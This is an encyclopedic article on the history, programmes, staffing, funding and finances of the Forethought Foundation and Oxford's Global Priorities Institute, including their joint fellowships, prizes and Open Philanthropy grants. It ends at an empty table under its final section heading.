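# The Forethought Foundation and Oxford's Global Priorities Institute

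## What the two organisations were and how they divided the work

The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) was a research institute at the University of Oxford that opened in 2018 and closed at the end of July 2025. The Forethought Foundation for Global Priorities Research was a project inside an Oxford charity. William MacAskill, a philosopher who also held a post at GPI, founded Forethought in 2018 to complement the institute. The foundation's programmes had ended by 2024. Both promoted academic research on how to use limited resources to do the most good. GPI employed researchers and brought visitors to Oxford, while the Forethought Foundation set out to support people at other universities.

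Both organisations grew out of effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and argument to look for the most effective ways of helping others, then try to act on what they find, for instance through their donations or careers. Global priorities research is the academic side of that search. In its 2018–19 annual report, the Global Priorities Institute built the field around one question: what should someone with a fixed amount of resources do if they want to do as much good as possible? The field draws mostly on philosophy and economics. *Updates from the Global Priorities Institute and how to get involved* (Global Priorities Institute, 2018) lists the topics of the institute's first working groups. One group asked whether a donor who dislikes risk should prefer well-understood health programmes to attempts at preventing human extinction that are unlikely to succeed. Another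 worked on the best rate of economic growth when new technologies raise consumption but also bring a risk of catastrophe.

Much of this work concerned longtermism, the view that the effects of our actions on the very long-run future matter most, or among the most, in deciding what to do. Hilary Greaves, GPI's director, and MacAskill stated a strong version of it precisely. They argued that in a wide range of decisions, the best option, judged by what one can foresee when choosing, is among a fairly small set of options with the best foreseeable effects on the very long run. If they are right, a decision-maker can often ignore the short run altogether. GPI's own researchers also pursued objections to the view, including the objection that nobody can foresee effects so remote. David Thorstad, for example, who joined as a postdoc in 2020, argued that the view holds in far fewer decisions than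 its defenders suppose.

### Two foundings in 2018

GPI's staff released a first research agenda at the end of 2017, and GPI became an institute of the University of Oxford in January 2018. The university announced the opening on 6 April in *Global Priorities Institute opens at Oxford* (2018), which lists as donors Luke Ding, Shamil Chandaria and the Open Philanthropy Project, a large American grant-maker. The university's companion page, *New Global Priorities Institute opens*, places the institute in the Faculty of Philosophy, with close ties to the Department of Economics. The months of preparation probably explain why MacAskill dates a GPI position from 2017 on a personal website.

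The Forethought Foundation's founding is harder to date, because it was announced in December 2018 but work on it may have begun earlier. The EA Forum's *Forethought Foundation*, a wiki entry on the effective altruism movement's main discussion site, dates the launch post to 4 December 2018. In that post, MacAskill described the foundation as joint work with Laura Pomarius, its assistant director, and said the Centre for Effective Altruism was incubating it. But three weeks earlier, someone had commented under GPI's update that doctoral students outside Oxford could now apply for the foundation's fellowship. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2021* also gives October 2017 as the start of MacAskill's directorship of Forethought, more than a year before the launch post.

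### The division of labour as announced

MacAskill described the foundation's main mission as complementing GPI. GPI had programmes that let researchers at any career stage take part in research in Oxford. The foundation would extend this work beyond Oxford and support academics worldwide.

The two organisations had nearly the same intellectual aims. In its launch post, the foundation invited work that defended or criticised caring primarily about very long-term impact, work on what such a concern implies for decisions today, and work that mattered for the long-term future even if it was not about long-term impact. The foundation planned to start with economics and philosophy, GPI's two disciplines, and hoped to expand to the humanities and social sciences more generally within a few years.

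That autumn, GPI's Parfit and Atkinson scholarships brought graduates to Oxford for a DPhil, the university's doctorate, and its prizes went to students already enrolled on one. A doctoral student at Princeton would have had to move to Oxford to get either. To fill this gap, the foundation offered the Global Priorities Fellowship, a stipend for master's and doctoral students. It also planned major research grants for academics, but at launch it could only take expressions of interest.

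The foundation would also help GPI by improving the experience of its visitors, saving its staff time and advising on strategy. The first two sound like administration, and GPI was short of administrative staff. In November 2018 it was looking for a Head of Research Operations to run its events, finances and fundraising from private donors. For the advice on strategy, the foundation already had a close tie to GPI, since MacAskill was on GPI's research staff.

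### What each legal form made easy or hard

GPI was part of the university, and its researchers held university posts. GPI's *New releases* advertised its first philosophy posts as four-year contracts in the Oxford philosophy department, with no required teaching, on condition that the researcher spend at least half of their time on GPI's research agenda. GPI's *Senior Research Fellow in Philosophy* (2021) advertised a four-year Grade 8 post with a salary of £42,149 to £50,296, and its *Pre-doctoral Research Fellow in Economics* (2020) advertised a Grade 6 post at £29,176 to £34,804 for one or two years. These jobs were attractive to people hoping for an academic career because they offered time to write for good journals in a department with a strong reputation. Being part of the university also allowed GPI to offer scholarships for an Oxford doctorate and to have junior visitors work alongside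 its own researchers.

The drawback, judging by these adverts, was some rigidity, since pay came in grades and contracts ran for a fixed term. Oxford's rules may or may not have let GPI pay stipends to students enrolled elsewhere. Neither the launch post nor GPI's November 2018 update gives such a restriction as the reason for creating a second body, so it would be a guess to say that the university's rules made the foundation necessary.

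A charity could pay people anywhere, provided the grant served its charitable objects. The trustees of the Centre for Effective Altruism wrote that they made grants only where there was a clear tie to those objects. This constraint is loose because the objects include any charitable purpose the trustees choose. In the year to June 2021 the charity gave about £1.39 million to individuals. It also paid universities directly, including Edinburgh (£150,677), Virginia (£51,701) and St Andrews (£49,428). The list of payments covers all of the charity's projects and does not link these three to Forethought. In the same report the trustees counted Forethought among the programmes that "support distributed researchers".

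Unlike a university, the foundation awarded no degrees and had no faculty to join. Applicants for its fellowship had to be full-time students, so their degrees and supervision came from their own universities.

The Centre for the Governance of AI, another Oxford group, left the university in November 2021 and became a project of the same charity, where it later hired a team and started its own fellowship. GPI stayed in the university until it closed.

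### The plan for 2019 and 2020

The launch post set a fundraising target of £1.5 million for two years of work, of which the foundation had raised £450,000. MacAskill gave a rough budget:

| Planned spending, 2019 and 2020 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Staff and contractors | £300,000 |
| Programmes (fellowships, small research grants, PhD scholarships and others) | £650,000 to £1 million |
| Office rent and expenses, travel, software, training | £170,000 |
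| Total | £1.12 million to £1.47 million |

Programmes thus made up between 58 and 68 per cent of the plan, which fits an organisation that meant mostly to give money away. They still needed donors, as the foundation had slightly less in hand than the £470,000 budgeted for staff and office. The major research grants were not in the budget because MacAskill expected to recommend them directly to large donors. Some of the early money came from within the same charity. EA Funds' *March 2019* (2019) lists a $64,000 grant to the foundation from a pooled donation fund that another of the charity's projects ran.

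### Independence postponed, and a charity with several names

MacAskill and Pomarius also intended to turn the foundation into an independent UK charity in 2019, but this did not happen. In the accounts to June 2021, the trustees still described Forethought as "a sub-organisation within CEA". Forethought had a restricted fund, which is money that a charity must keep separate and spend only on a stated purpose. GPI also had a restricted fund in those accounts, but the trustees described it as a research institute at the University of Oxford and listed it among the charity's affiliates.

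Effective Ventures' *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2022* (2022) also describes Forethought as "primarily a project" of the UK charity, with some support from its American sister organisation. In the 2023 report, the trustees call the charity's relation to its projects fiscal sponsorship, an arrangement in which a charity gives a project its legal identity, employs its staff and holds its money. The 2024 report still lists Forethought among the projects. Forethought left on 28 February 2025, according to the 2025 report. By then it was a research group on advanced AI with a largely new team, and the grant-making foundation described in the 2018 launch post had never become a separate charity.

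The charity changed its name, which makes the accounts harder to follow. The Charity Commission's *Governance Effective Ventures Foundation*, an entry in the official register for England and Wales, lists one charity, number 1149828, registered on 20 November 2012 and previously named Centre for Effective Altruism. One project inside the charity, which ran conferences, supported local groups and hosted the EA Forum, was also called the Centre for Effective Altruism. EV Ops, the team that handled operations for the projects, explained that the board renamed the charity to end the confusion between the two. Giving What We Can's *Announcement* (2022), published by a sister project that September, gives a slightly different reason, the growing number of projects under the old name.

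The charity was renamed the Effective Ventures Foundation and then the Effective Ventures Foundation (UK), or Effective Ventures UK for short. Its community-building project kept the old name, the Centre for Effective Altruism. The "Centre for Effective Altruism" in the launch post is therefore the same legal parent as "Effective Ventures" in the later accounts. The 2020–21 accounts, the first in this series, already list Forethought as a separate project alongside the community-building project.

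### Where the line blurred

GPI always worked with academics outside Oxford, although under a strict reading of the launch post they were the foundation's responsibility. Its staff saw increasing global priorities research across academia as a key part of their mission. In 2018–19 they ran two general workshops and one on the economics of catastrophe, where outside academics could present early ideas in three-minute talks.

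The pandemic then moved the workshops online, which made it easier to join from abroad. In its review of 2020–21, the Global Priorities Institute (GPI) reported that 61 economists and 118 philosophers from outside the institute had attended three of them, 48 of whom gave presentations. Outside authors contributed eight papers to GPI's working paper series that year and had agreed to write 29 of the 33 chapters in a planned volume of essays on longtermism. GPI also planned to commission work from external academics in 2022, which was close to the foundation's own purpose.

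The foundation did its own research from the start. Two of the four people on its founding team were research fellows, Aron Vallinder in philosophy and Philip Trammell in economics, and it was hiring again in March 2021. Their work was hard to tell apart from GPI's. GPI's November 2018 update listed a paper by Trammell among those that "the GPI team are working on", weeks before the launch post introduced Trammell as a Forethought research fellow. GPI's history page marks Trammell as a research affiliate, not as staff, and gives Vallinder no mark, although Vallinder co-wrote a GPI technical report with MacAskill and Teruji Thomas. Having an economist nearby was useful to GPI because its founders were philosophers and it had no full-time postdocs in economics until autumn 2020.

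The announced division of work fits student funding best. GPI's scholarships were for Oxford doctorates, while the foundation's stipends could go to students who stayed at their own universities. The division was always approximate for research and contact with academics.

The two organisations later came to divide the work differently, by audience. Up to 2021, the charity's trustees described Forethought's aim as promoting academic work. In the accounts for 2021–22, they widened it to "academic and nonacademic work", including the presentation of effective altruism and longtermism in social and traditional media. That year's main objectives included publishing and marketing MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*. The following year, Forethought promoted translations of the book and put public figures in touch with the media. In their plans for 2022, GPI's staff still called research output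 their "bread-and-butter product" and set targets for publishing papers in journals.

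## The fellowships, visits and prizes they ran together

The two organisations initially divided their work most clearly in student funding, with the Forethought Foundation running a fellowship and the Global Priorities Institute running a summer visit. The two programmes shared an application form for 2022 and merged in 2023. The organisations also gave joint prizes for papers in philosophy and economics.

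### Two separate programmes

The foundation advertised its Global Priorities Fellowship on 19 November 2018, two weeks before the launch post. The advert, PhilJobs' *Global Priorities Fellowship*, offered five part-time, remote places starting in September 2019. Applicants could live in any country and needed no experience of global priorities research. The stipend was £5,000 a year, which the foundation encouraged fellows to spend on research expenses such as conference fees or a computer. Fellows could apply for extensions until they finished their degree. They could also see a productivity coach and attend a yearly workshop with more senior researchers, and the foundation covered the workshop's costs.

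The most valuable offer was full funding for a doctorate. Only fellows could apply for it, and the foundation told them they would have "a good chance" of getting it. It is unclear how many received it.

The foundation took on at least 14 fellows in 2019, since its *Global Priorities Fellows* lists 14 members of that year's cohort who returned for 2020. The five places advertised on PhilJobs, a philosophy job site, may have been for philosophers alone, as only four of the 14 were clearly working on philosophy doctorates. Most of the others were economists. Philip Trammell, a member of the foundation's founding team, was also one of the fellows.

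GPI's Early Career Conference Programme was slightly older, having first run in summer 2018. In its second year, GPI hosted 14 early-career researchers for up to about eight weeks. Each worked closely with a GPI researcher on a project related to the institute's research agenda, often one unconnected to the visitor's earlier work. At the end they all presented their projects at a conference, and GPI gave a prize for the best write-up. Ten academics further along in their careers also visited GPI that year, mostly in the summer so that their stays would overlap with the programme.

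GPI wanted to hire, especially in economics, and its staff described the visiting programme as one of the ways they were building a "hiring pipeline". By summer 2021 the visit had shrunk to four weeks and the intake had grown to 26. That year's programme was probably online, as GPI's workshops were, and its senior visitors took part remotely.

Fellows got money for at least a year and occasional contact with one another, while visitors got a few weeks of close supervision. A student could benefit from both, which is presumably why the organisations began to combine the two programmes.

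### One application for 2022

For 2022, the Global Priorities Institute and the foundation ran a joint application process. Anyone admitted to the June visit would automatically receive a Global Priorities Fellowship unless they opted out. Applicants could also win the fellowship without joining the visit. This was the only option for master's students, because the visit was for doctoral students, postdocs and early-career faculty.

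Owen Clifton, a doctoral student in philosophy at Queen's University in Canada, received both awards. His project was about whether non-consequentialists should be longtermists, according to Queen's University's *Owen Clifton wins Global Priorities Fellowship*. Non-consequentialists think the rightness of an act depends on more than how good its results are, so they may have reasons to resist longtermism that consequentialists lack.

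Under the 2022 rules, an applicant in Clifton's position went through these steps:

1. The student sent in one application, with a CV, the names of two referees, a short statement of interest and a research proposal of up to one page. The proposal could be a detailed plan or just a note of which parts of GPI's agenda appealed. Someone applying for the fellowship alone sent a writing sample instead.
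2. The organisers contacted the referees themselves with a short form, and aimed to reach shortlisted candidates before 15 February.
3. If admitted to the visit, the student became a fellow without applying again.
4. The student spent 6 June to 1 July in Oxford, working on the project with a supervisor and exchanging comments with the other visitors. The stay included a two-day GPI workshop and ended with the conference.

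The foundation provided the £5,000 stipend, with supervision from GPI's researchers. Antony Millner, Julian Jamison and other senior visitors were also available to supervise in economics. GPI's part of the package included travel and accommodation, which suggests that GPI paid for them, although the organisers did not say whose budget the money came from.

Postdocs admitted to the visit also became fellows, but without the stipend. The fellowship mostly gave them a place in the community, an invitation to the fellows' event and optional coaching.

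The fellowship had become less generous in the meantime. Fellows could now renew the stipend only for a second year, whereas the first cohort had been able to apply for extensions until the end of their degrees. The organisers also no longer listed full doctoral funding among the benefits.

### The 2023 merger

The following year the organisers replaced both programmes with the Oxford Global Priorities Fellowship. According to the call for applications, PhilEvents' *Oxford Global Priorities Fellowship*, it would run from 12 June to 7 July 2023, with a deadline in mid-January. The main changes were these:

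| | Joint application, 2022 | Merged fellowship, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Ways to become a fellow | With or without the June visit | Only with the four-week programme |
| Open to master's students | Fellowship only | The whole programme |
| Main task in Oxford | A research project | A proposal for a research project |
| Final event | Conference | Workshop for feedback on the proposals |
| The following year | Possible second year of stipend | Reunion, and a chance to present the finished paper |
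| Stipend | £5,000 for the first year, except for postdocs | £5,000, except for those no longer in graduate study |

The new task was more realistic, because four weeks is short for a paper on an unfamiliar subject. The visitors of 2019 had had up to twice as long. Participants now left with a plan, and GPI encouraged them to carry it out at home and meet their supervisor again within the next year. Anyone who finished the project, or a closely related one, could present it at GPI's workshop the following June, and the best such paper would win a prize. The reunion coincided with that workshop, so former fellows would also meet the next cohort.

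Until 2022, students at other universities could hold the foundation's fellowship while spending little or no time in Oxford. After the merger, they could stay enrolled elsewhere, but those who could not come to Oxford for the full four weeks could no longer get the money. The foundation still provided that money, according to the Global Priorities Institute's description of the programme. GPI supplied the supervision, and the offer again included travel and accommodation.

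The same description, written for the round after 2023, shows some smaller changes. GPI would consider a few applicants from psychology. It asked for one reference, and for a page on two or three ideas instead of a single proposal. Former Forethought fellows who had never done the summer visit could apply, but would not usually get a second stipend.

### The planned return in 2025

The fellowship programme that the Global Priorities Institute (GPI) shared with Forethought did not run in 2024. GPI's *Current job openings* shows that it also offered no Parfit or Atkinson scholarships that year. GPI planned to run the fellowship again from 15 June to 10 July 2025.

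The programme probably did not take place, though the evidence is indirect. GPI still called the dates "expected" and the stipend "to be confirmed". It also said in one place that applications would open in autumn or winter 2024, and in another that they would open in autumn or winter 2025, which was after the programme was due to end and after GPI had closed.

The workshop dates also suggest that the fellowship did not run in 2025. In 2021, 2022 and 2023 the summer programme overlapped with one of GPI's numbered workshops. The Global Priorities Institute's *Oxford Workshops on Global Priorities Research* places the fifteenth in December 2024, and PhilEvents' *The 16th Oxford Workshop on Global Priorities Research* advertises the next for June 2026, so there seems to have been no workshop in June 2025. GPI stayed open until the end of July and could have run the fellowship without one, but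 neither organisation appears to have announced a 2025 cohort.

If a 2025 programme did run, it is unclear who funded it. GPI had named the foundation as the source of the stipend, subject to confirmation, but the foundation's own programmes had ended by 2024.

### The joint prizes

The prizes were open to a much wider group than the fellowships. Anyone could win the main prize, and graduate students had their own category. Authors could enter their own papers or nominate someone else's. For the 2022 round, a paper had to have come out in 2021 as a publication or working paper, unless it was written specially for the prize. It also had to count as global priorities research, but it did not need to address a question from GPI's agenda.

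The organisers reserved the right not to judge very long entries. For unpublished papers, as a guide, this meant more than 45 pages in economics or 10,000 words in philosophy. They did not name the judges when they announced the winners. The Forethought Foundation's *Prizes in Global Priorities Research* describes the competition as having run "for the past few years", with a gap in 2021.

In each of the two disciplines, the Global Priorities Institute and the foundation offered £3,000 for the best paper overall, £2,000 for the best by a graduate student and £1,000 for runners-up. Students with strong entries could also get a £200 commendation. The 2022 results were:

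| Award | Paper | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Best overall | "On two arguments for fanaticism" | Jeffrey Sanford Russell |
| Runner-up | "The procreative asymmetry and the impossibility of elusive permission" | Jack Spencer |
| Runner-up | "Training effective altruism" | Sultan Mehmood, Shaheen Naseer and Daniel L. Chen |
| Runner-up | "A soul's view of the optimal population problem" | David de la Croix and Matthias Doepke |
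| Best student paper, philosophy | "Strong longtermism and the challenge from anti-aggregative views" | Karri Heikkinen |
| Best student paper, economics | "The mortality cost of carbon" | Danny Bressler |
| Student commendation | "The comparative development legacies of Dutch colonial rule and The Vorstenlanden in Java" | Matthew Chen |

Russell wrote about fanaticism, the idea that a tiny chance of enormous value can be worth more than a certain but modest good. Fanaticism matters for longtermism because some long-term projects have only a very small chance of success. The rules provided for a top prize in each discipline, but the organisers named only one overall winner, a philosophy paper. At the advertised rates, the awards in the table total £10,200.

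Fikri Pitsuwan's "Intergenerational experimentation and catastrophic risk" won a separate prize for papers from the 2021 visit. Philip Schoenegger received a commendation for an experimental study of how people choose between sure and risky charitable giving.

Both student winners were fellows of the foundation, Bressler since 2019 and Heikkinen in the 2022 cohort. The foundation may have selected its fellows well, or few students outside its network may have written on these topics. None of the authors in the overall category appears among the returning fellows of 2019 or in the 2022 cohort, so the main prize did go to people who had not been fellows.

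Each organisation also had its own prizes. The Forethought Foundation's *Winners of the 2020 Undergraduate Thesis Prize* records awards of £2,000 for undergraduate work. GPI's Parfit and Atkinson prizes were a form of student support. According to GPI's *The winner of the Derek Parfit Memorial Prize has been announced*, they were worth £5,000 a year for up to nine terms, with at most two awarded each year.

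### What became of the participants

The fellowship grew quickly. The Forethought Foundation's *Global Priorities Fellows* lists 37 fellows for 2022. About half were in economics and most of the rest in philosophy, but they also included a law student in Melbourne and a psychologist at University College London. Only four of the 37 were studying at Oxford, as were three of the 14 returning fellows from 2019. By this measure, the foundation did what it had set out to do. It is unknown how many of the 37 also came for the June visit, or how large the 2023 cohort was.

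Hayden Wilkinson is the clearest case of a fellow who went on to work in the field. Wilkinson's CV lists the fellowship in 2019, a visiting post at GPI from that November and a postdoctoral post there from 2021. Wilkinson also presented the paper "In defence of fanaticism" at a Forethought seminar and at GPI in 2020, and published it in the journal *Ethics* in 2022. But Wilkinson was already committed to the field before the fellowship, which at most helped Wilkinson stay in it. The same CV lists a job at the Centre for Effective Altruism in 2016 and another as GPI's Head of Research Operations in 2018.

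Several other fellows appear in the list of publications the Global Priorities Institute released when it closed. David Rhys Bernard, a 2022 fellow, wrote a 2023 working paper with two GPI researchers on estimating a policy's long-term effects before long-term data exist. Petra Kosonen, a 2019 fellow, contributed a paper on tiny probabilities and the far future. Leora Sung, another 2022 fellow, published "Time bias and altruism" in *Mind* in 2024. Harry Lloyd wrote a 2021 working paper on discounting the future before joining the 2022 cohort.

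It is harder to show that a paper began in one of the programmes. The best candidate is Pitsuwan's, which won the prize for the 2021 visitors. GPI made it a working paper in 2022 and still listed it as one in 2025.

GPI's list of placements at universities such as Berkeley, Stanford and MIT covers its predoctoral programme in economics, which employed research assistants and junior researchers before they started a doctorate. The list is therefore not evidence of what the fellowships achieved. The two groups overlapped, however. Maxime Cugnon de Sévricourt was a predoctoral fellow at GPI, then began a doctorate at Georgetown, which is on the list, and was a second-year student there when profiled as a 2022 Forethought fellow. That placement came before the fellowship, so it was not a result of it.

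Neither organisation seems to have compared its participants with similar applicants it turned down, which would have been a fairer test than a list of successes. In its review of 2020–21, the Global Priorities Institute acknowledged that it had no agreed quantitative measures of its progress in encouraging others to work on its topics, and relied on crude ones such as the number of papers published. Its staff began designing better measures in 2021, but paused the work when their Research Manager resigned.

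## The people, money and offices they shared

William MacAskill held posts at the Forethought Foundation and GPI, and sat on the board of the charity that housed the foundation. The two organisations also shared researchers, a building and a large funder, and the charity held money for both.

### MacAskill's posts and the other people in common

MacAskill's posts at Forethought and GPI apparently both began in 2017. In June 2022, GPI's *Our team* page listed him as a Senior Research Fellow in philosophy and as chair of the advisory board. He was also one of the charity's trustees, who are legally responsible for running it. The Centre for Effective Altruism's accounts for 2020–21 already list him as a trustee, and Effective Ventures dates his resignation to 21 September 2023. The charity did not pay its trustees in 2021–22, so he earned no salary from it for directing Forethought that year.

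The charity's accounts for 2020–21, 2021–22 and 2023–24 do not list Hilary Greaves or Eva Vivalt, who both directed GPI, among the trustees. Greaves was director in June 2022, when Vivalt, an economist, was a senior research affiliate. Vivalt later took over as director.

Ten people sat on GPI's advisory board with MacAskill in June 2022. Most were senior academics, such as the philosophers Peter Singer and Onora O'Neill and the economist Michael Kremer. But one worked for 80,000 Hours, a careers project inside the same charity as Forethought. Another, Luke Muehlhauser, was a research analyst at Open Philanthropy, GPI's main institutional funder. The board's name suggests it advised GPI and did not manage staff, though its exact powers are unclear.

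Of Forethought's first researchers, Philip Trammell had the closest ties to GPI. Trammell was a research affiliate and, in 2022, an Atkinson Scholar, which means that GPI was supporting Trammell's Oxford doctorate. GPI's final list of publications includes five of Trammell's papers, among them a technical report on whether donors should invest their money and give later. Aron Vallinder does not appear on the 2022 staff page, and Vallinder's tie to GPI was mostly through co-authorship. In 2021, *The Journal of Philosophy* published "The Evidentialist's Wager", a paper by Vallinder, MacAskill and three others on how to act when unsure which theory of rational choice is correct.

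### Research that both organisations could count

GPI lists MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022) among the books by its staff, but the charity's trustees treated it as Forethought's project. Progress on the manuscript was the only achievement they reported for Forethought in 2020–21. The two descriptions are compatible because GPI marked authors who worked at the institute, regardless of who had paid for the work, while the trustees were reporting on a project whose staff and money they were responsible for. Adding the two organisations' outputs together would count the book twice.

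GPI also published "The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework" (2022), a technical report by MacAskill, Vallinder and Teruji Thomas, a senior research fellow at GPI. The framework is a way of estimating the long-term value of bringing about some state of affairs, such as a law or a social norm. It multiplies three quantities:

value = significance × persistence × contingency

Significance is the average value of each extra year a state of affairs lasts. Persistence is how many years it lasts if someone brings it about. Contingency is the share of those years in which it would not have existed otherwise.

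Suppose a campaign wins a law that stays in force for 100 years, and each year of the law is worth 2 units of well-being. Without the campaign, parliament would have passed the same law 20 years later, and it would have ended at the same time. The contingency is then 20/100, or 0.2, and the campaign is worth 2 × 100 × 0.2 = 40 units, which is the value of the 20 extra years. Ignoring contingency would give 200 units, five times the correct value.

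### A restricted fund for each

Forethought was the charity's own project, so Forethought's restricted fund covers most of what it did. GPI's fund covers only part of the institute's finances, because GPI also had money at the university, including its reserves.

| Year to June | Forethought spending | Forethought balance at year end | GPI spending | GPI balance at year end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
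| 2020 | £536,298 | £1,538,923 | £15,224 | £495,547 |
| 2021 | £625,011 | £769,374 | £182,340 | −£408,685 |
| 2022 | £3,949,494 | −£2,077,067 | £554,937 | −£963,622 |
| 2023 | £1,733,458 | £1,024,511 | £1,093,369 | £50,199 |
| 2024 | £599,532 | £277,259 | £222,589 | £760,174 |

A negative balance means the charity had paid a project's bills out of other money and expected a donor to make up the difference. The rows cover only the British charity, except the 2022 row, which also includes its American sister.

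Forethought's fund was healthy at first. It received about £1.6 million in the year to June 2020, more than the foundation's 2018 fundraising target for two years. Then in 2021–22 its spending rose to more than six times the previous year's level. Effective Ventures breaks the £3,949,494 down as follows:

- £1,660,504 for direct marketing costs
- £960,881 for other direct costs, including £506,220 for salaries
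- £851,806 for grants
- £476,303 for support costs

Forethought spent nearly twice as much on marketing as on grants that year. The trustees did not itemise the marketing, but promoting *What We Owe the Future* was one of the foundation's main aims. Grants more than tripled in cash terms, but their share of spending fell from 41 per cent to 22 per cent.

The resulting deficit was less serious than it looks, because a donor gave Forethought a grant that cleared it. The parties completed the agreement after the end of June, so the charity could not count the money as income for that year. The British charity on its own began the next financial year with Forethought's fund at −£100,741, so most of the shortfall, about £1.98 million, must have been on the American side. The trustees wrote that the American charity had incurred some of the book's marketing costs, which probably explains much of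 this.

The British fund recovered in 2022–23, when it received £1,542,469 of income and a transfer of £1,316,240, apparently from the charity's general funds. The following year its recorded income was −£147,720. Several other projects also had negative income, perhaps because the charity returned or passed on money it had already counted.

### The move to Trajan House

In the year to June 2021, GPI and the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), another Oxford research institute, moved into Trajan House on Mill Street in Oxford. The charity's trustees reported that the move and refurbishment had cost more than expected and had put both institutes' funds into deficit. The building was also the charity's registered office, and the trustees later described it as a place for promoting research and giving in effective altruist causes.

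The charity spent only £182,340 from GPI's fund that year but transferred another £721,892 out of it. It also transferred £2,230,484 out of FHI's fund and £146,090 out of Forethought's. The three transfers total within £10 of the net amount it moved from restricted to unrestricted funds that year. In the same period it spent about £1.9 million on improving leased property. The trustees explained the year's transfers only in general terms, but these three were probably the occupants' contributions to the building. If so, FHI paid 72 per cent of the total, GPI 23 per cent and Forethought 5 per cent.

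The following year GPI's fund had no income, and its share of the rent and running costs increased its deficit. GPI had reserves at the university, so the deficit was not a sign that the institute was running out of money. But the charity covered GPI's office costs until a donor paid them, while MacAskill was a trustee of the charity and held two positions at GPI.

### Open Philanthropy's grants

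Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, lists six grants to GPI, worth about $17.6 million in total.

| Date | Amount | Route to GPI |
|---|---|---|
| February 2018 | £2,410,953 over five years ($3.11 million) | Americans for Oxford |
| April 2020 | $3.30 million | University of Oxford |
| June 2021 | £2,391,333 over four years ($3.33 million) | University of Oxford |
| August 2022 | £2,005,206 over two years ($2.30 million) | Not stated, probably the university |
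| February 2023 | £2,065,000 ($2.51 million) | Effective Ventures |
| October 2023 | £2,395,000 in two grants ($3.08 million) | Effective Ventures and the University of Oxford |

Open Philanthropy made the first grant through Americans for Oxford, a charity that passes American donations to the university, and topped it up in August 2019. GPI planned to use the money to hire three early-career research fellows and two operations staff, rent a larger office, host visitors and run seminars, according to Open Philanthropy's *Global Priorities Institute — General Support*. Open Philanthropy said the 2020 grant was for hiring more research fellows. It gave the 2021 grant for general support, again through the university.

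Open Philanthropy does not say how it sent the August 2022 grant, but the money probably did not go through Effective Ventures. The charity's accounts show that GPI's fund there received £2,067,189 in the year to June 2023. All but £2,189 of that came from the February 2023 grant, which Open Philanthropy sent through Effective Ventures for operating costs. The February grant was almost exactly enough to clear GPI's deficit and pay for the year's spending from the fund.

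The October 2023 money was also for operating costs, according to *Global Priorities Institute — General Support (October 2023)* from Good Ventures, a foundation that pays for many of the grants Open Philanthropy recommends. The document does not show how the money was divided between the two grants. GPI's fund at the charity took in £932,564 in the year to June 2024. If all of that came from the October grants, the university received the other £1.46 million or so, and only about a fifth of Open Philanthropy's money for GPI passed through the charity.

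Forethought received much less under its own name. Open Philanthropy records an undated grant of £278,488 (about $349,000) for the foundation's work promoting academic research on global priorities. That grant would have covered only about 13 per cent of the combined deficit in June 2022. The trustees did not name the donor who cleared the deficit.

Open Philanthropy also paid for offices:

- It gave $776,271 in two grants to the University of Oxford and the Centre for Effective Altruism. Open Philanthropy named Forethought, FHI and GPI as the organisations that would share the new office with the centre.
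- In December 2022 it gave Effective Ventures £1.5 million ($1.84 million) for FHI's office space, which several other organisations shared, according to Good Ventures' *Effective Ventures Foundation — Office Space*.
- Two later grants to Effective Ventures were for an office in Oxford. Open Philanthropy gave £244,000 in a grant labelled 2023, and Open Philanthropy gave $500,000 in one labelled 2024. Neither description names the building or its occupants.

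GPI therefore benefited from some Open Philanthropy money beyond its six grants. The amount is hard to determine because the office grants are not broken down by occupant.

### How independent was GPI?

These ties could have made it harder for GPI's researchers to reach conclusions that MacAskill or Open Philanthropy disliked. MacAskill and Greaves had written the best-known defence of strong longtermism. MacAskill was also promoting longtermism to the public through Forethought while chairing GPI's advisory board. Open Philanthropy funded GPI's research posts and helped to pay for its office. By 2025 the charity also relied on Open Philanthropy for most of its funding, according to Effective Ventures.

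Nick Beckstead, a member of Open Philanthropy's staff, investigated its 2018 and 2021 grants to GPI and became a trustee of the charity on 1 July 2021, just after the second grant. The 2021 grant went through the university, so it did not add to the charity's funds. A committee, not Beckstead alone, decided the size of the 2020 grant and the first office grants.

Open Philanthropy's reasons for funding GPI also changed. It made the 2018 grant out of an interest in effective altruism, and the 2021 grant to help build a community of researchers on humanity's long-run future. From August 2022 it classed its grants to GPI as work on global catastrophic risks. A funder can influence which questions an institute studies without objecting to any particular answer. GPI came to publish a good deal on AI and catastrophic risk, though its researchers may well have chosen those topics anyway.

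Their university posts gave them some protection, since neither Forethought nor its parent charity could dismiss them. The protection was weaker over the long run, because many posts were fixed-term and GPI needed grants to create new ones.

David Thorstad wrote several papers against common longtermist arguments while GPI depended on Open Philanthropy's grants. One of them, "High Risk, Low Reward" (*Philosophy and Public Affairs*, 2023), questions whether people who think the risk of extinction is high should also think that reducing it has astronomical value.

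In the paper's simplest model, each century that humanity survives is worth v, and the chance of extinction is r in every century. The expected value of the future is then v(1 − r)/r, which is small when r is large. At a risk of 20 per cent per century, it is only 4v. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f adds f × v. Even removing this century's risk would add the value of just one century, because the next century carries the same risk. To get an astronomical value, a longtermist has to argue that the risk will later fall to a very low level and stay there.

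Thorstad published another critical paper, "Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk", in *Ethics* in 2024, and edited GPI's volume of essays on longtermism with Greaves and Jacob Barrett. MacAskill, who chaired GPI's advisory board, had argued that the present is unlikely to be an unusually influential time in history. Andreas Mogensen, a member of GPI's leadership team in 2022, published a critical reply in *Analysis* in 2024.

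Forethought had invited criticism of longtermism from the start, and one of its joint prizes with GPI went to Karri Heikkinen's paper on a challenge to it. But the prize was a small commitment compared with £1.66 million of marketing, and most of Forethought's public work in those years promoted longtermism.

Journals provide a further check by sending papers to referees who are independent of the author's employer and funder. The two clearest examples of shared work did not have this check, because a commercial publisher published *What We Owe the Future* and GPI itself published the report on significance, persistence and contingency.

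It is also unclear how the charity's board handled MacAskill's several roles. By 2025 the trustees kept a register of conflicts of interest and began every meeting by asking whether there were new ones to declare. MacAskill had left the board by then, and the accounts for 2021–22 do not show who approved the spending on a trustee's book.

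## How the partnership ended, 2023 to 2025

The Forethought Foundation and GPI ended about a year apart. Neither organisation seems to have announced an end to the partnership itself.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
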